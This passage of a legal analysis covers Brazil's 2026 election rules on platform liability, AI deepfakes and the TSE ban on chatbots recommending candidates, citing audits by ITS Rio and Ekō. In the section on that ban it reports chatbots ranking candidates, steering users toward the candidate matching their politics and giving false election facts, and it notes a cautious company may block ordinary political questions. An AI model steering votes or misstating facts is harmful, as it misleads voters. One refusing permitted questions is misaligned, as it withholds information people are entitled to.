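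The legal basis was Article 9-D of the TSE's advertising resolution, which Bellizze read as imposing a duty of care for the integrity of the election. The Supreme Court uses the same term for a narrower duty, which concerns listed crimes and which a platform breaches only through systemic failure. The TSE applied its version to recommendation systems, advertising accounts and AI labels, none of which appear on the Supreme Court's list. The exception in item 2 gives the TSE considerable freedom in this area, at least until someone challenges how the TSE uses it.

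### Are the judges legislating?

Critics can argue that the thesis resembles a statute, since it has 14 items, including a closed list of crimes, a definition of systemic failure, a 60-day deadline and a duty to maintain a Brazilian office. Covington's lawyers wrote that the ruling went further than the fake news bill, and that the Lula government had turned to the court after failing to pass that bill. If so, the government obtained more from the court's eleven justices than it could get from the 513 deputies. Mendonça and Nunes Marques partly dissented in 2026 from the items on self-regulation, complaint channels and published rules, which are also the furthest from the two original disputes.

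The court replies that Article 19 left constitutional rights without enough protection, which it calls a partial omission, and that its interpretation applies only "until new legislation" passes. The general rules in its thesis end with an appeal to Congress to write that legislation.

This answers part of the objection. The justices had to decide whether Facebook owed damages to the woman impersonated by the fake profile, and striking down Article 19 without replacing it would have left every judge to invent a standard. But they did not need to design a system of transparency reports to decide her case. The rule is also less temporary than it sounds, because it has no end date and Congress had already failed to agree on a replacement. In 2026 the court added that the executive may regulate platforms' duties within its constitutional powers, as the government had already begun to do by decree,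 which makes a new law less urgent.

Congress can legislate quickly. In 2025 it passed a statute protecting children and adolescents online within weeks of an influencer's viral videos on the subject, but it did not rewrite Article 19.

Lawyers make a similar objection to the TSE's AI rules. In December 2025, one told Correio Braziliense (2025) that only the legislature could create a general legal framework for AI, so the TSE could not do it by resolution. Ulisses Alves da Conceição, who chairs the AI commission of the bar association in the Federal District, told the newspaper that the court could not ignore real threats to elections just because Congress had passed no law, but that the Constitution still limited what it could do. He accepted rules on identifying AI-generated campaign material. It is harder to defend holding platforms liable on that basis when they have not disobeyed an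 order, because this decides who pays for a third party's wrong, and Congress had already decided that in the Marco Civil and the Elections Law.

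## The 2026 rules for campaigns and platforms

The TSE adopted Resolution 23.755 on 2 March 2026. In addition to addressing platform liability, the resolution bans new AI images of candidates in the last days before a vote, lets judges shift the burden of proof in disputes over synthetic content, and requires platforms to explain in writing how they will follow the rules. It first applied to the general elections of October 2026.

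### How the court wrote the text

Nunes Marques, then the TSE's vice-president, led the revision. His working group included staff from several of the court's departments and its programme against disinformation, as well as the official who handles its contacts with the ANPD. According to his report, attached to the resolution, the regional electoral courts sent suggestions and the public could comment on the draft at a hearing on 4 February. The court received 326 contributions on electoral advertising, the second-highest number for any resolution under revision. All seven members voted for the final text.

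Public comment led the court to drop at least one provision from the draft. The provision would have let private individuals pay to promote criticism of the government before the official campaign, as long as they did not refer to the election. Boselli and colleagues saw this as a shortcut to paid negative advertising and report that speakers at the hearings strongly criticised it.

Other requests failed. The research institute IRIS asked in its *Contribuições à Resolução do TSE sobre propaganda eleitoral* (2026) for the rules to follow the Supreme Court's new duty of care, but the adopted text does not mention that duty. Nunes Marques thanked the electoral prosecution service for its "valuable" contributions but did not list them or say which ones he had refused.

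### The blackout period

Article 9-B, §3-A bans new synthetic content that uses the image, voice or words of a candidate or public figure, from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it. During this blackout, nobody may publish, repost or pay to promote such content, even with a correct label. The resolution counts both periods from the end of voting, so on a literal reading the blackout for the first round, on Sunday 4 October, began on Thursday afternoon. AI-generated landscapes and invented narrators remain legal if they comply with the other rules.

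Nunes Marques said the ban was meant to prevent unwanted surprises at the most critical point of the election. The court's deadlines support this reasoning, because a first ruling on a complaint takes four or five days. Boselli and colleagues presume that the court had a recent Argentine case in mind. Hours before the 2025 legislative elections in the city of Buenos Aires, an AI-generated video showed former president Mauricio Macri announcing that his party's candidate, Silvia Lospennato, had withdrawn and asking people to vote for a rival.

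They also point out that the Macri video would have been illegal in Brazil on any day of the campaign, because the 2024 deepfake ban already covered the image and voice of any person. They conclude that the blackout may prohibit only what was already prohibited. But the blackout is broader. The deepfake ban applies to audio and video used to harm or favour a candidacy, whereas the blackout also covers still pictures and applies regardless of purpose. Since September 2026, when the court narrowed its definition of a deepfake to realistic content, the blackout has also covered obviously artificial videos that are legal during the rest of the campaign.

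### A cartoon posted on Wednesday and shared on Saturday

Suppose that on 30 September, four days before the first round, a campaign posts an AI-generated cartoon of its candidate explaining a tax plan. The cartoon has the required opening notice and watermark, and the campaign names the tool it used. Under the March wording, the cartoon might still have been a deepfake because it imitates a real person's face and voice. Under the September definition it is legal, since nobody would mistake it for a recording. If the campaign pays to promote the cartoon, it must declare the use of AI in a field that the platform has to provide.

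The campaign may leave the cartoon online when the blackout starts on Thursday, because the rule bans publishing, reposting and promoting but does not require anyone to delete older material. A separate rule on all paid election advertising requires paid promotion to stop 48 hours before the vote.

On Saturday a supporter reposts the cartoon on a public profile. Whether this is legal depends on the word "new" in the ban on reposting. If it means first published after the blackout began on Thursday afternoon, the repost is legal. If every repost counts as new, the repost is illegal, but the word has no effect. The first reading is better because it avoids this problem and fits the court's aim, since a cartoon that has circulated since Wednesday is no longer a surprise.

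The TSE (2026) made this less certain in July with Ordinance 463, its instructions for the platforms' compliance plans. The ordinance describes the platforms' task as blocking the reposting and paid promotion of AI content, and omits the word "new". An ordinance cannot widen the resolution it implements, but a company that designs its filter from the ordinance will block the supporter's repost. Even a company that adopts the narrower reading may be unable to tell that a file first appeared on another service on Wednesday.

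The supporter could also cite Article 27, which lets courts limit what an identifiable voter writes online only if it offends the honour or image of a candidate or party, or spreads facts that the voter knows to be untrue. An accurate cartoon about taxes does neither. But the 2026 text tells courts to read this protection together with Article 9-C, which contains the deepfake ban. Boselli and colleagues think this leaves the position of AI satirists unclear.

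| Variation during the blackout | Result |
|---|---|
| The campaign posts a new cartoon with a different script | Banned, even with a label |
| The campaign posts a new AI landscape without people | Legal with a label |
| The campaign posts a new photograph of the candidate, with lighting corrected by AI | Unclear, because the exemption for image quality concerns labels |
| The supporter sends Wednesday's cartoon to a closed family group | Legal under the exemption for private messages |

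If a post breaks the blackout, the platform must remove it immediately, with or without a court order, and becomes jointly liable under Article 9-E if it does not. A platform unsure whether the supporter's cartoon breaks the blackout therefore has good reason to delete it. The court may also investigate a breach as an abuse of power.

### Copies and wrongful removals

Article 9-E now requires platforms to remove posts that reproduce banned content "in whole or in part" once they know of a court order. This new duty closes a gap in the 2024 rules because it also covers forged videos of candidates.

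A platform that was not involved in the original case may not know about the order, so judges can have it notified, either on their own initiative or at the complainant's request. The TSE's public repository of decisions is of little help because it covers only falsehoods that affect the electoral process. Boselli and colleagues add that in 2024 it was incomplete and hard to understand, and that the court missed the chance to improve it.

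The phrase "in whole or in part" makes it easier to remove a forgery that someone has cropped or given a new soundtrack. Read literally, it also covers a fact-checker's video that shows ten seconds of the forgery to explain how it was made. The article has no exception for journalism, and the platform has to decide first whether two posts are equivalent.

Boselli and colleagues welcome much of the resolution, but they warn that wrongly removing legitimate posts can distort an election just as disinformation can. When a platform removes certain paid posts without a court order, Article 28, §4-B guarantees the user reasons and an appeal. The user can also ask a judge to restore the post, but then has to show that it was lawful. Boselli and colleagues call these guarantees pioneering but too narrow, because they apply only to paid posts. The resolution gives no equivalent right to someone whose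 ordinary post a platform removes under Article 9-E.

Ordinance 463 partly answers this objection. Platforms must describe how users can contest decisions, how long a reply takes and what safeguards prevent interference with lawful content. They must also explain how they measure false positives (lawful posts their systems wrongly flag). The ordinance also states that the results a platform promises are not content removal quotas.

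These requirements should make errors easier to see, but they do not change platforms' incentives. A platform risks liability if it leaves up a post that breaks the rules, but the resolution sets no penalty for deleting a lawful post.

### Who has to prove that a video is fake

The person who files an electoral complaint normally has to prove it. Under Article 9-I, a judge may reverse this burden in disputes about AI-generated content if technical difficulties make manipulation excessively hard for the complainant to prove. The judge must give reasons for the reversal. The person responsible for the content then has to show how and at which stages of production they used AI, and that the information is true.

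The rule helps a candidate who knows that a recording is false but cannot show how someone made it. Boselli and colleagues accept that aim but worry that campaigns will use the rule against genuine recordings, forcing their opponents to spend time and money proving that a video is real. A volunteer who trims a clip on a phone leaves no technical log that an expert could audit. Someone who reposts a video may never have had the original file, and AI detectors still make too many errors to establish on their own whether a video is real.

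The requirement to give reasons offers some protection, but the article applies to complaints about AI-generated content, and the parties often disagree about whether the content is AI-generated. An accused person who used no AI cannot describe the stages at which they used it. The demand for proof of truth does not suit satire either, since a joke may contain no factual claim to prove. A sensible judge would ask the complainant for some initial evidence of manipulation before reversing the burden. The accused has only two days to prepare a defence, so a careful campaign now needs to keep its raw footage and editing files.

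Article 9-J allows electoral courts to sign agreements with universities and other bodies whose staff can examine digital forgeries. Regional courts had disagreed in 2024 about whether a deepfake finding required an expert, and such agreements could at least make experts easier to find. But the article does not require courts to sign them, and it sets no time limit for expert reports. Parties can still hire specialists from elsewhere.

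### Fake accounts and paid clips

Article 38-A sets stricter conditions for removing an account than the 2022 disinformation order set for suspending one. The account must be demonstrably fake or belong to a user who does not exist outside the digital world, such as a bot. It must also have been used repeatedly to commit electoral crimes or to spread claims about the election that an electoral court has already ruled false. A judge can order the removal only in a case in which the accused can present a full defence.

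Boselli and colleagues consider this an improvement on the draft, which did not require any unlawful conduct. Judges can still suspend real people's accounts under an older provision, but they must now state how long the suspension will last.

The platforms' position is less clear. Article 38-A allows them to delete profiles on their own initiative "only" if the profiles are fake or automated. But Article 9-E makes them liable if they do not immediately make certain accounts unavailable, including accounts that threaten electoral staff, and some of these belong to real people. Boselli and colleagues suggest that "unavailable" could be read as a temporary measure and "deletion" as a permanent one. A platform could then suspend a real person's account over a threat but would have to leave permanent removal to a judge.

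Article 29 of the resolution now also bans competitions that reward people for posting political clips from real accounts. Campaigns used these competitions in 2024 to inflate a candidate's apparent popularity.

### Compliance plans

Article 125-B requires platforms to file a compliance plan that lists the measures they will take under each rule, with deadlines and measurable indicators. MidiaNews' *TSE aperta fiscalização de big techs; tempo e equipe são gargalos* (2026) describes it as the court's first tool for making the main platforms provide such detailed information. The idea was already discussed before the vote in IDP's *Integridade da Informação nas Eleições e Plataformas Digitais* (2026), a February study with a chapter on compliance plans as a form of co-regulation, in which companies design measures that a public authority supervises.

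In March, Boselli and colleagues identified two weaknesses in the article. It left unclear whether the plans would be public, and it linked them to the registration a company needs to sell election advertising. A platform could therefore claim to ban such advertising, avoid filing a plan and carry the advertisements anyway.

The TSE ordinance of July addressed both problems. It applies to social networks, search engines, messaging services with public channels or open groups, and services that let users generate synthetic content, whether or not they sell election advertising. The usual threshold is five million monthly users in Brazil, but the court can request a simplified plan from a smaller service that has a significant effect on the election. If the court finds paid election content on a platform that claims to ban it, the platform must follow the rules for platforms that sell election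 advertising unless it can document that it tried to prevent the sale.

Each plan has a public part and a restricted part. The public part must describe every measure and report its overall results. Only designated TSE staff may see the restricted part, which can include test methods and other sensitive details. A company may also withhold information from the court, for example because it is a trade secret. The court's president decides whether the reason is good enough, and if it is not, the TSE publicly records partial non-compliance.

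Mendes (2026), in *Planos de big techs ao TSE citam rótulos para IA*, reported on 3 September that eleven platforms had filed plans. The electoral courts' website carries the public versions of at least four:

- Google's *Plano de Conformidade* (2026) covers YouTube, Google Search and the chatbot Gemini.
- X Brasil's *Plano de Conformidade* (2026) covers the social network X and its chatbot Grok.
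- Kwai's *Plano de Conformidade Eleitoral* (2026) covers a short-video app and its sale of paid promotion to campaigns.
- Telegram's *Plano de Conformidade* (2026) covers the messaging app's public functions.

Publication lets outsiders compare a company's promises with its conduct. This is useful because researchers who examined platform policies had trouble finding the rules and reporting channels, according to Conectas' *Digital platforms still fail to protect the integrity of elections, study says*. The researchers found no specific election policy for Grok.

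The timetable made the plans much less useful in 2026. The ordinance appeared in the official gazette on 30 July, and the plans were due on 16 August, the day the official campaign began. A company has at least ten business days to answer each request for clarification or changes, so two rounds would take about four of the seven weeks before the first vote. MidiaNews reports that the TSE did not reply when asked how many people would review the plans. In an article from the newspaper Folha de S.Paulo that MidiaNews republished, Boselli said that the plans could serve as a laboratory for other countries, but that companies might not be able to comply with the whole ordinance in this election.

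The penalties are also uneven. The TSE can name a company that files nothing and demand the missing data directly. If a company's plan is inadequate, the TSE can withdraw its registration, which stops the company from selling election advertising. This penalty matters to Meta or Kwai but does not affect a platform that sells no such advertising. The ordinance sets no fine for a bad plan, although candidates, parties and prosecutors can sue over a breach. A company with an approved plan is still liable if it later breaks the rules. Final reports are due on 19 December 2026, almost two months after the run-off.

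### No watermark duty for AI developers

Campaigns must label synthetic content, and the 2026 text forbids AI services to recommend candidates or make sexual images of them. It does not require developers to build a watermark into what their models generate, an omission that the election lawyer Fernando Neisser criticises. A watermark would help judges and platforms recognise AI content even when the person who posts it does not disclose it.

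According to its table of replies, the TSE rejected a proposal made during the consultation to extend joint liability to services that generate banned deepfakes, unless they could show that they had acted diligently and within a reasonable time. Under Ordinance 463, large AI services must explain how they identify and label synthetic content and how often they test their safeguards, but the court does not prescribe a method.

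There is a good argument for leaving a general watermark duty to Congress. A developer often cannot know whether a picture will end up in a campaign, so an effective rule would have to cover nearly all output, including holiday photographs and product advertisements. That goes well beyond electoral advertising, and the stalled AI bill already contains a similar requirement. Until Congress acts, the TSE must work with voluntary measures, on which it has made more progress than Neisser expected in March. The TSE (2026) announced new memorandums of understanding in July. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic and ElevenLabs, a company that makes synthetic voices, according to Contado's *TSE e big techs se unem para combater fake News* (2026).

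Neither a watermark rule nor a memorandum would cover every tool, because someone who runs an openly available model on a private computer can switch off its watermark with no service provider to stop them.

### Private messages

Article 33, §2 still exempts messages that individuals send privately or in restricted groups, if the recipients have agreed to receive them. The resolution's rules on electoral advertising, including the deepfake ban and the blackout, do not apply to these messages. A voter who forwards a forged video to relatives on the eve of the election therefore does not break the resolution, although posting the same video on a public profile would.

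This is a large gap in a country where much political content circulates through WhatsApp. Forgeries in closed groups are also harder for the targeted candidate to discover and answer. The technology branch of Lula's party, the PT, listed private messaging apps among the risks the 2026 rules should address (*Contribuições do Setorial Nacional de Ciência & Tecnologia*, 2026).

Platforms could enforce the blackout in private conversations only by inspecting them, and the Constitution protects the secrecy of communications. The Supreme Court kept the old court-order rule for private messages for a similar reason. The exemption covers only individuals, so a party that sends a video to thousands of phones cannot rely on it. It also lifts only the resolution's own rules, so the Electoral Code's crime of knowingly spreading false facts about candidates can still apply.

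Large groups are difficult to classify because the resolution does not specify how many members a "restricted" group may have, or whether a group that anyone with a link can join still counts as restricted. Openness seems to matter more than size under Ordinance 463, which requires plans from messaging services with open groups, public channels or broadcast lists of indeterminate reach. Telegram's plan likewise limits its measures to public communication. By that test, an invitation-only group of 900 party members would be exempt and an open group of 50 would not, even though a forgery can spread much further from the larger group.

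## The ban on chatbots recommending candidates

Most of the TSE's AI rules govern people who post content or platforms that host it. Article 28, §1-C of the advertising resolution, which the court added in March 2026, limits what an AI system itself may produce. It applies to every application provider that offers such a system and forbids four things, even when the user asks for them:

- ranking, recommending, suggesting or prioritising candidates, campaigns or parties;
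- giving opinions, stating a preference, recommending a vote, or favouring or disfavouring anyone in the election, directly or indirectly;
- creating or altering photographs or videos that show a candidate in a scene of sex, nudity or pornography;
- writing election advertising that amounts to political violence against women.

Nunes Marques told the TSE that the ban on recommendations would keep algorithms from interfering in how people decide their vote. He linked the ban on sexual images mainly to the dignity of women, although its wording protects all candidates and only candidates. That ban is the easiest of the four to apply, because companies can block such images without giving up any legitimate use. The limits on political advice are much harder to define.

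### Comparing candidates without ranking them

If a voter asks a chatbot to compare two candidates' health programmes, an answer that describes both in equal detail does not rank them, even though it names one first. If she then says she wants lower taxes and asks which candidate suits her better, an accurate answer would suggest a candidate. The words "even when the user asks" seem to rule this out, although she chose the criterion herself. If she asks who is ahead in the polls, the answer is literally a ranking, although newspapers publish the same ranking every week.

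The resolution does not distinguish between reporting facts that come in an order, such as poll results, and adding a verdict of the chatbot's own, though a sensible reading would allow the first and forbid the second. The Institute for Technology and Society (ITS Rio), which audits chatbots' answers about the election, found it unclear what the four verbs in the first item cover. There is no settled case law, so ITS Rio's *Boca de IA* (2026) treats any ranking of candidates as a violation, whatever the criteria.

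The word "indirectly" could extend the ban further. Caparroz (2026), in *IAs não dizem em quem votar, mas quase sempre citam Lula primeiro*, reports a survey by the Fundação Getulio Vargas, a Brazilian university. The AI systems it tested avoided recommending a vote, but they named Lula before his main rival, Flávio Bolsonaro, in 98.7% of the answers that mentioned both. Caparroz cautions that this is not a sign of political preference. Lula was the sitting president and led several polls, which could explain the order. If the order of names counts as indirect favouring, a company would have to shuffle them for each user and decide how to treat minor candidates, whom most systems rarely mention.

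### The ITS Rio audits

The name *Boca de IA* plays on *boca de urna*, the illegal canvassing of voters outside polling stations. ITS Rio tests seven systems: ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, Grok, DeepSeek, Perplexity and Claude. In the first two rounds, the researchers opened a new free account on each service and asked each question in a new conversation, so that earlier exchanges would not affect the answer. They asked who was running for president, whom to vote for, who was the best candidate, and who would be best on crime, health and the economy. They also asked for the best candidate for governor in five states, and whether Brazilians could trust the voting system.

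The March round, just before the court published the rule, used 13 prompts, for a total of 91 answers. The May round, about two months after the rule took effect, used 12 prompts, for a total of 84 answers. A fourth round, from 2 to 6 July, covered the races for governor in all 26 states and the Federal District. The table shows the share of answers in which each system ranked candidates, by ITS Rio's broad reading.

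| System | March, before the rule | May | July | July, presidential questions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 100% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Perplexity | 100% | 91% | 76% | 50% |
| Gemini | 91% | 91% | 82% | 67% |
| ChatGPT | 82% | 91% | 94% | 67% |
| DeepSeek | 73% | 36% | 85% | 100% |
| Claude | 17% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| Meta AI | 0% | 100% | 97% | 83% |
| Average | 66% | 78% | 90% | 81% |

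In its report on the May round, ITS Rio points out that chatbots' ranking of candidates increased after the rule, the opposite of the intended effect. The increase came entirely from Meta AI, and the average for the other six systems fell from 77% to 74%. In March, Meta AI declined to discuss which candidate was best. Meta replaced the underlying model in early April, and by May the chatbot was producing lists and tables of candidates, some with a section on what people were saying on social networks. ITS Rio considers the new model a possible cause of the change.

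The decreases cannot be credited to the rule either. DeepSeek's score halved between March and May, and it more often sent users to the electoral courts' websites, which looked like compliance, but by July it was ranking candidates in 85% of its answers. The samples were also small. The percentages for the first two rounds suggest about 11 questions on candidates per system, so ChatGPT's rise from 82% to 91% would be a single answer. Chatbots can answer the same question differently each time, and the reports do not mention repeating any questions. There was no comparison group, and the field of candidates changed between rounds.

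July's 90% is not directly comparable with May's 78%. The percentages published in Terra's *Quem é o melhor candidato?* (2026) fit 33 questions per system, or 231 answers, of which about 209 ranked candidates. Most of those questions concerned governors, compared with fewer than half of the candidate questions in May, and the systems in July ranked candidates for governor more often (93%) than candidates for president (81%). In July, ITS Rio also counted answers that singled out one candidate or named only a few without explaining the choice, a criterion the two earlier reports do not state.

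Under this broad definition, Claude and Grok both scored 100% despite giving very different answers. Claude opened every reply about the "best candidate" by declining to give an opinion, then offered an overview that, in ITS Rio's view, put the candidates in order. Asked about the best candidate for governor of Ceará, Grok began by calling Ciro Gomes the "strongest" in the polls (Alves, 2026, *IAs violam regra eleitoral em 90% das respostas analisadas*). The audits therefore show that chatbots kept ordering candidates after the ban, but the percentages don't measure the share of answers that recommended voting for a particular candidate.

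Some answers came closer to a recommendation. In May, when asked about the best candidate for governor of São Paulo, Perplexity named Tarcísio de Freitas as the strongest, partly because Polymarket, a foreign betting site, gave him an 82.5% chance of winning. The answer treated popularity as a measure of quality. It also relied on Polymarket's odds even though Brazil had banned trading in election contracts in April.

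Other answers fully complied with the ban. When asked in July about the best candidate for governor of Pernambuco, DeepSeek named nobody and suggested comparing proposals, records and alliances. ChatGPT gave only criteria for choosing when asked whom to vote for as president, the first time since March that it had not ranked candidates in reply to that question.

ITS Rio now also collects answers every day through the companies' programming interfaces, and researchers can request the archive, according to the project's website, *Boca de IA*. Daily data would make it easier to distinguish lasting changes from chance variation, although answers collected this way may differ from those in the consumer apps.

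### Advice that follows the voter's politics

Ekō, an international group that campaigns for corporate accountability, tested how chatbots answer when they have information about a user's views, which new accounts do not show. Between 24 June and 1 July, its researchers put the same 25 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Meta AI for each of three invented voters, one right-wing, one progressive and one neutral. Most of the time the chatbots recommended a vote that matched the profile, according to *Alucinação eleitoral* (2026), a Diário da Região editorial on the study. Grok suggested Flávio Bolsonaro to the right-wing voter, adding that voting for Lula made no sense given that profile, and suggested Lula to the progressive voter.

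This breaks the rule more clearly than an ordered list does. Its effect on an election is harder to judge, because a recommendation that matches a voter's existing views may change few votes. It could still matter in races where voters know the party but none of the candidates.

Ekō also counted wrong answers. According to Lopes (2026), *Chatbots erram sobre eleições e chegam a sugerir candidatos, diz estudo*, 24% of Meta AI's answers were partly or wholly incorrect, compared with 12% for ChatGPT and Grok and 8% for Gemini. Meta AI's errors included a denial that former president Jair Bolsonaro had been convicted or imprisoned. ITS Rio, which asked different questions, found errors in 4% of answers in both March and May. In March, a user received an answer from Perplexity that Brazil would have no presidential election in 2026.

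Article 28, §1-C does not address such mistakes. A chatbot that gives the wrong registration deadline complies with the paragraph because it favours no candidate, even though the error could prevent someone from voting. The paragraph also does not address answers that undermine trust in the count. Less than two weeks before the first round, Mori (2026) reported in *Plataformas de IA generativa têm reforçado desconfiança no sistema eleitoral, diz estudo* that a study by the research centre InternetLab had found that generative AI tools reinforced distrust of the electoral system.

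### What the companies and prosecutors did

A few weeks after the TSE adopted the rule, the news agency AFP asked ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini to name the best candidates, and all three ranked them. ChatGPT listed Tarcísio de Freitas among the "technically" best options, although he had already ruled out running for president. OpenAI told AFP that it trains ChatGPT not to favour candidates and keeps refining its models. Google said that Gemini responds to users' prompts and that its replies do not necessarily reflect the company's views. This is a weak defence, because the rule applies even when the user asks for a recommendation. AFP's *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026) reports that the agency could not reach X, whose users consult Grok directly on the network.

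The companies made more formal commitments in August, because their compliance plans had to cover Article 28. OpenAI filed a plan centred on ChatGPT on 16 August and published it on its website. All the ITS Rio rounds described here came before these plans. The Fundação Getulio Vargas survey, published the day before the first round of the election, reports that systems avoided recommending a vote, but it does not establish that the plans changed anything. Claude was already declining to recommend anyone in July, although ITS Rio counted all its answers that month as violations.

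The Federal Prosecution Service (MPF) joined the monitoring through an agreement with ITS Rio. MPF's *Acordo de Cooperação* (2026) requires an MPF working group to analyse the audit reports and contact any AI provider that breaks the electoral rules. The MPF added the report on the May round to one of its case files. The working group must also forward to regional electoral prosecutors any suspected crimes of electoral disinformation that ITS Rio finds in the media. For chatbots, the agreement requires only contact with the company, and the May report mentions no lawsuit or fine against a provider.

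### A prohibition without a penalty

Article 28, §1-C sets no sanction. The Elections Law's ordinary fines are for people who post unlawful material and candidates who benefit from it, so they do not fit a chatbot's private answer to one user. Diogo Rais, an electoral lawyer, told AFP that the court could impose a daily fine, but no rule fixes the amount in advance and the company could challenge it.

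A daily fine is the most realistic option. Elsewhere in the same resolution, the court expressly allows such fines to enforce judges' orders and cites the Code of Civil Procedure, which a judge could probably apply to an AI company too. But this kind of fine pressures a company to obey an order and does not punish the answers a chatbot gave before anyone complained. The order would also have to specify what the company must change, which is harder than ordering it to remove a post that can be identified by its web address.

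The legal basis for the ban is also open to challenge, because neither Congress nor the Supreme Court has said that a chatbot's answer to a private question is election advertising. When the Supreme Court defended the TSE's powers online in 2023, it was dealing with harmful falsehoods, whereas a chatbot can recommend a candidate using only true facts.

The court's power over a foreign provider depends on whether the provider wants to stay in Brazil. OpenAI's American operating company, OpenAI OpCo, LLC, submitted the August plan itself. A company with many Brazilian users has reason to cooperate. Michelotti and Dourado worry about what Brazilians call "mini-techs", small firms that sell AI services without a local representative and are hard to trace. Some offer apps that undress people in photographs, so the ban on sexual images of candidates may be hardest to enforce against the companies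 most likely to break it. A judge can fine such a firm but may find no assets in Brazil to collect. Suspending the service would also achieve little, since the firm can reopen under another name.

### Arguments for and against the rule

The best argument for the ban is that talking with a chatbot can change how people intend to vote. In experiments around elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk with an AI model that argued for one of the two main candidates. Their Nature article, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, reports larger shifts in preference than video advertisements usually produce. However, those models were instructed to persuade, while a chatbot that lists candidates in the order of the polls is not arguing for any of them, so the experiments support a ban on advocacy better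 than a ban on ranking.

Voters who trust a chatbot may give weight to even its casual suggestions. Theo Araujo, director of the Amsterdam School of Communication Research, told AFP that voters are likely to see chatbots as neutral and examine their answers less critically. In a study of the 2025 Dutch elections, he found that one in ten people were likely to use chatbots to look for information about candidates. A single company's chatbot also answers millions of people, so a slight bias could reach far more voters than one person's advice, without opponents seeing it or being able to reply.

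But a voter in Brazil's general elections has to choose candidates for president, governor, the Senate and two legislatures. A tool that matches candidates to a voter's priorities could help, and the rule forbids it even when the method is open and the facts are correct. A cautious company may also block much more than the rule requires. In March, Meta AI was the only system that gave no rankings, but it also cited no official sources or press in any answer. Once, when asked who was running for president, it replied that it had found no specific information.

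A chatbot can comply with the ban and still be helpful. In May, DeepSeek ranked candidates less often than any other system and referred users to official sources in half its answers, more than any system except Gemini. Still, refusing every political question is easier for a company than training a chatbot to describe eight candidates evenly. The resolution bans favouring a candidate but does not require useful answers, so a company that fears a fine has good reason to refuse.

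João Victor Archegas of ITS Rio told Courthouse News that compliance could require structural changes to AI systems, because companies would find it difficult to build a separate version of a model just for an election. He also thinks many of the new rules are important for a fair vote. If he is right about the difficulty, a court with authority over a few months of campaigning in Brazil could affect how a model behaves in other countries and all year round.

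Besides retraining a model, companies can try to comply with the ban by giving it extra instructions for users in Brazil, or by filtering questions before they reach the model and answers before they reach the user. These methods can block an obvious request such as "Who should I vote for?" without a separate model. They are less reliable when a user asks for help with taxes, mentions the election halfway through and then asks which candidate's plan would cost her less.

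## The AI video of Jair Bolsonaro and the narrower definition of a deepfake

On 25 July 2026 the Liberal Party (PL) opened its national convention in São Paulo with a speech by an AI-generated copy of Jair Bolsonaro. Bolsonaro himself was under house arrest in Brasília, serving a sentence of 27 years and three months for plotting a coup after he lost the 2022 election. The convention nominated his son Flávio, a senator, for president. The TSE ruled on the video on 1 September, sixteen days into the official campaign, and used the case to narrow its definition of a deepfake.

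### The convention video

The recording opened with a spoken notice that it was "a simulation of my image and my voice" made with artificial intelligence, according to Correio Braziliense's *TSE contra a desinformação* (2026). The simulated Bolsonaro then complained of being "imprisoned and silenced by an arbitrary decision" and asked delegates to receive Flávio "with open arms", according to The Brazilian Report's *An AI Bolsonaro tests Brazil's election courts* (2026). The party streamed the event on YouTube.

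While Bolsonaro was still in a Federal Police building, Jornal do Tocantins reported on a PL plan to campaign without him that included cardboard figures and AI. PL deputies expected his absence would most hurt candidates who had no base in their states and relied on social media and ideological voters. In the first half of 2024, Bolsonaro had visited more than 20 cities in three large states to support local candidates. A digital copy could endorse hundreds of candidates in an afternoon, so the legality of the video mattered to many races besides Flávio's.

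By the next day, the federation of Lula's Workers' Party (PT) and two smaller parties, PCdoB and PV, had complained to the TSE. The federation argued that the video was electoral advertising, which was not allowed before 16 August, and that it broke the 2024 ban on deepfakes.

Flávio's lawyers replied that the video did not ask for votes. They called it a "technological puppet" with clear watermarks, comparable to the paper puppets and masks that campaigns have always used. The first argument had some legal weight, because the Elections Law generally treats praise of a future candidate as early advertising only if someone explicitly asks for votes. The watermarks were a weaker defence, since the ban has no exception for labelled deepfakes.

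### Two justices, two questions

The video also reached Alexandre de Moraes, the Supreme Court justice who supervises Bolsonaro's sentence. He had barred Bolsonaro from using social media, even through other people. After Flávio released a letter from his father, Moraes extended the ban to political statements in any medium. He responded to the video by giving Bolsonaro's lawyers 48 hours to say whether their client had authorised it.

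Either answer was risky for the family. *Uso de IA na disputa divide STF e TSE* (Souza, 2026) reports that Moraes considered authorisation a serious new violation, which could send Bolsonaro from house arrest back to prison. If Bolsonaro had not authorised the video, Moraes wrote, Flávio and the PL had disobeyed the court and the video might be a deepfake under electoral law. The lawyers answered that Bolsonaro had not authorised it and could not have done so, because he had been unable to receive visitors since 17 July. They added that his sons had always used his public image and he had never objected.

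This answer protected Jair Bolsonaro but left his son legally exposed. Moraes had described a deepfake as something made without the person's express authorisation, but the TSE's ban applies with or without it. Jair Bolsonaro's consent therefore mattered for his house arrest but not for the deepfake complaint.

José Jance Marques, a lawyer who researches AI at the University of Brasília, doubted that anyone could have made the video without Bolsonaro's involvement. He told Souza that the main cloning services require the person being cloned to read phrases and codes aloud in a live check. But someone with old recordings and an openly available model can avoid such checks, so the clone does not prove that Bolsonaro took part. Marques's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a convict whose political rights are suspended may not take part in an election, and a clone would let him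 do so indirectly.

Kassio Nunes Marques, the TSE's president and a Bolsonaro appointee to the Supreme Court, told the press that using AI could not be treated as a crime and that the technology was part of everyday life. Souza read the remark as a sign of how Nunes Marques would handle the federation's complaint. The two justices were mostly dealing with different questions, although the press presented them as opponents. Moraes was asking whether a prisoner or his family had disobeyed an order, while Nunes Marques was speaking about what campaigns in general may do.

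### August behind closed doors

By early August people were using the phrase *deepfake do bem*, or benign deepfake, for AI copies of real people that attack nobody and spread no lies. *TSE cria regras para uso de IA nas eleições* (Maffi, 2026) reports that the TSE's judges disagreed about whether the lack of intent to deceive made such videos lawful. The ban's text gives little support for such an exemption, because it forbids deepfakes that favour a candidate as well as those that harm one.

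The court was meanwhile preparing a guide to AI in elections with the Attorney General's Office, which represents the federal government in legal cases. The guide was to draw on an earlier booklet that advised against any deepfake of a candidate or public official and described even deepfakes of dead or fictitious people as banned. The judges had not settled the limits of the rule, but campaigns that followed this advice would have avoided breaking it.

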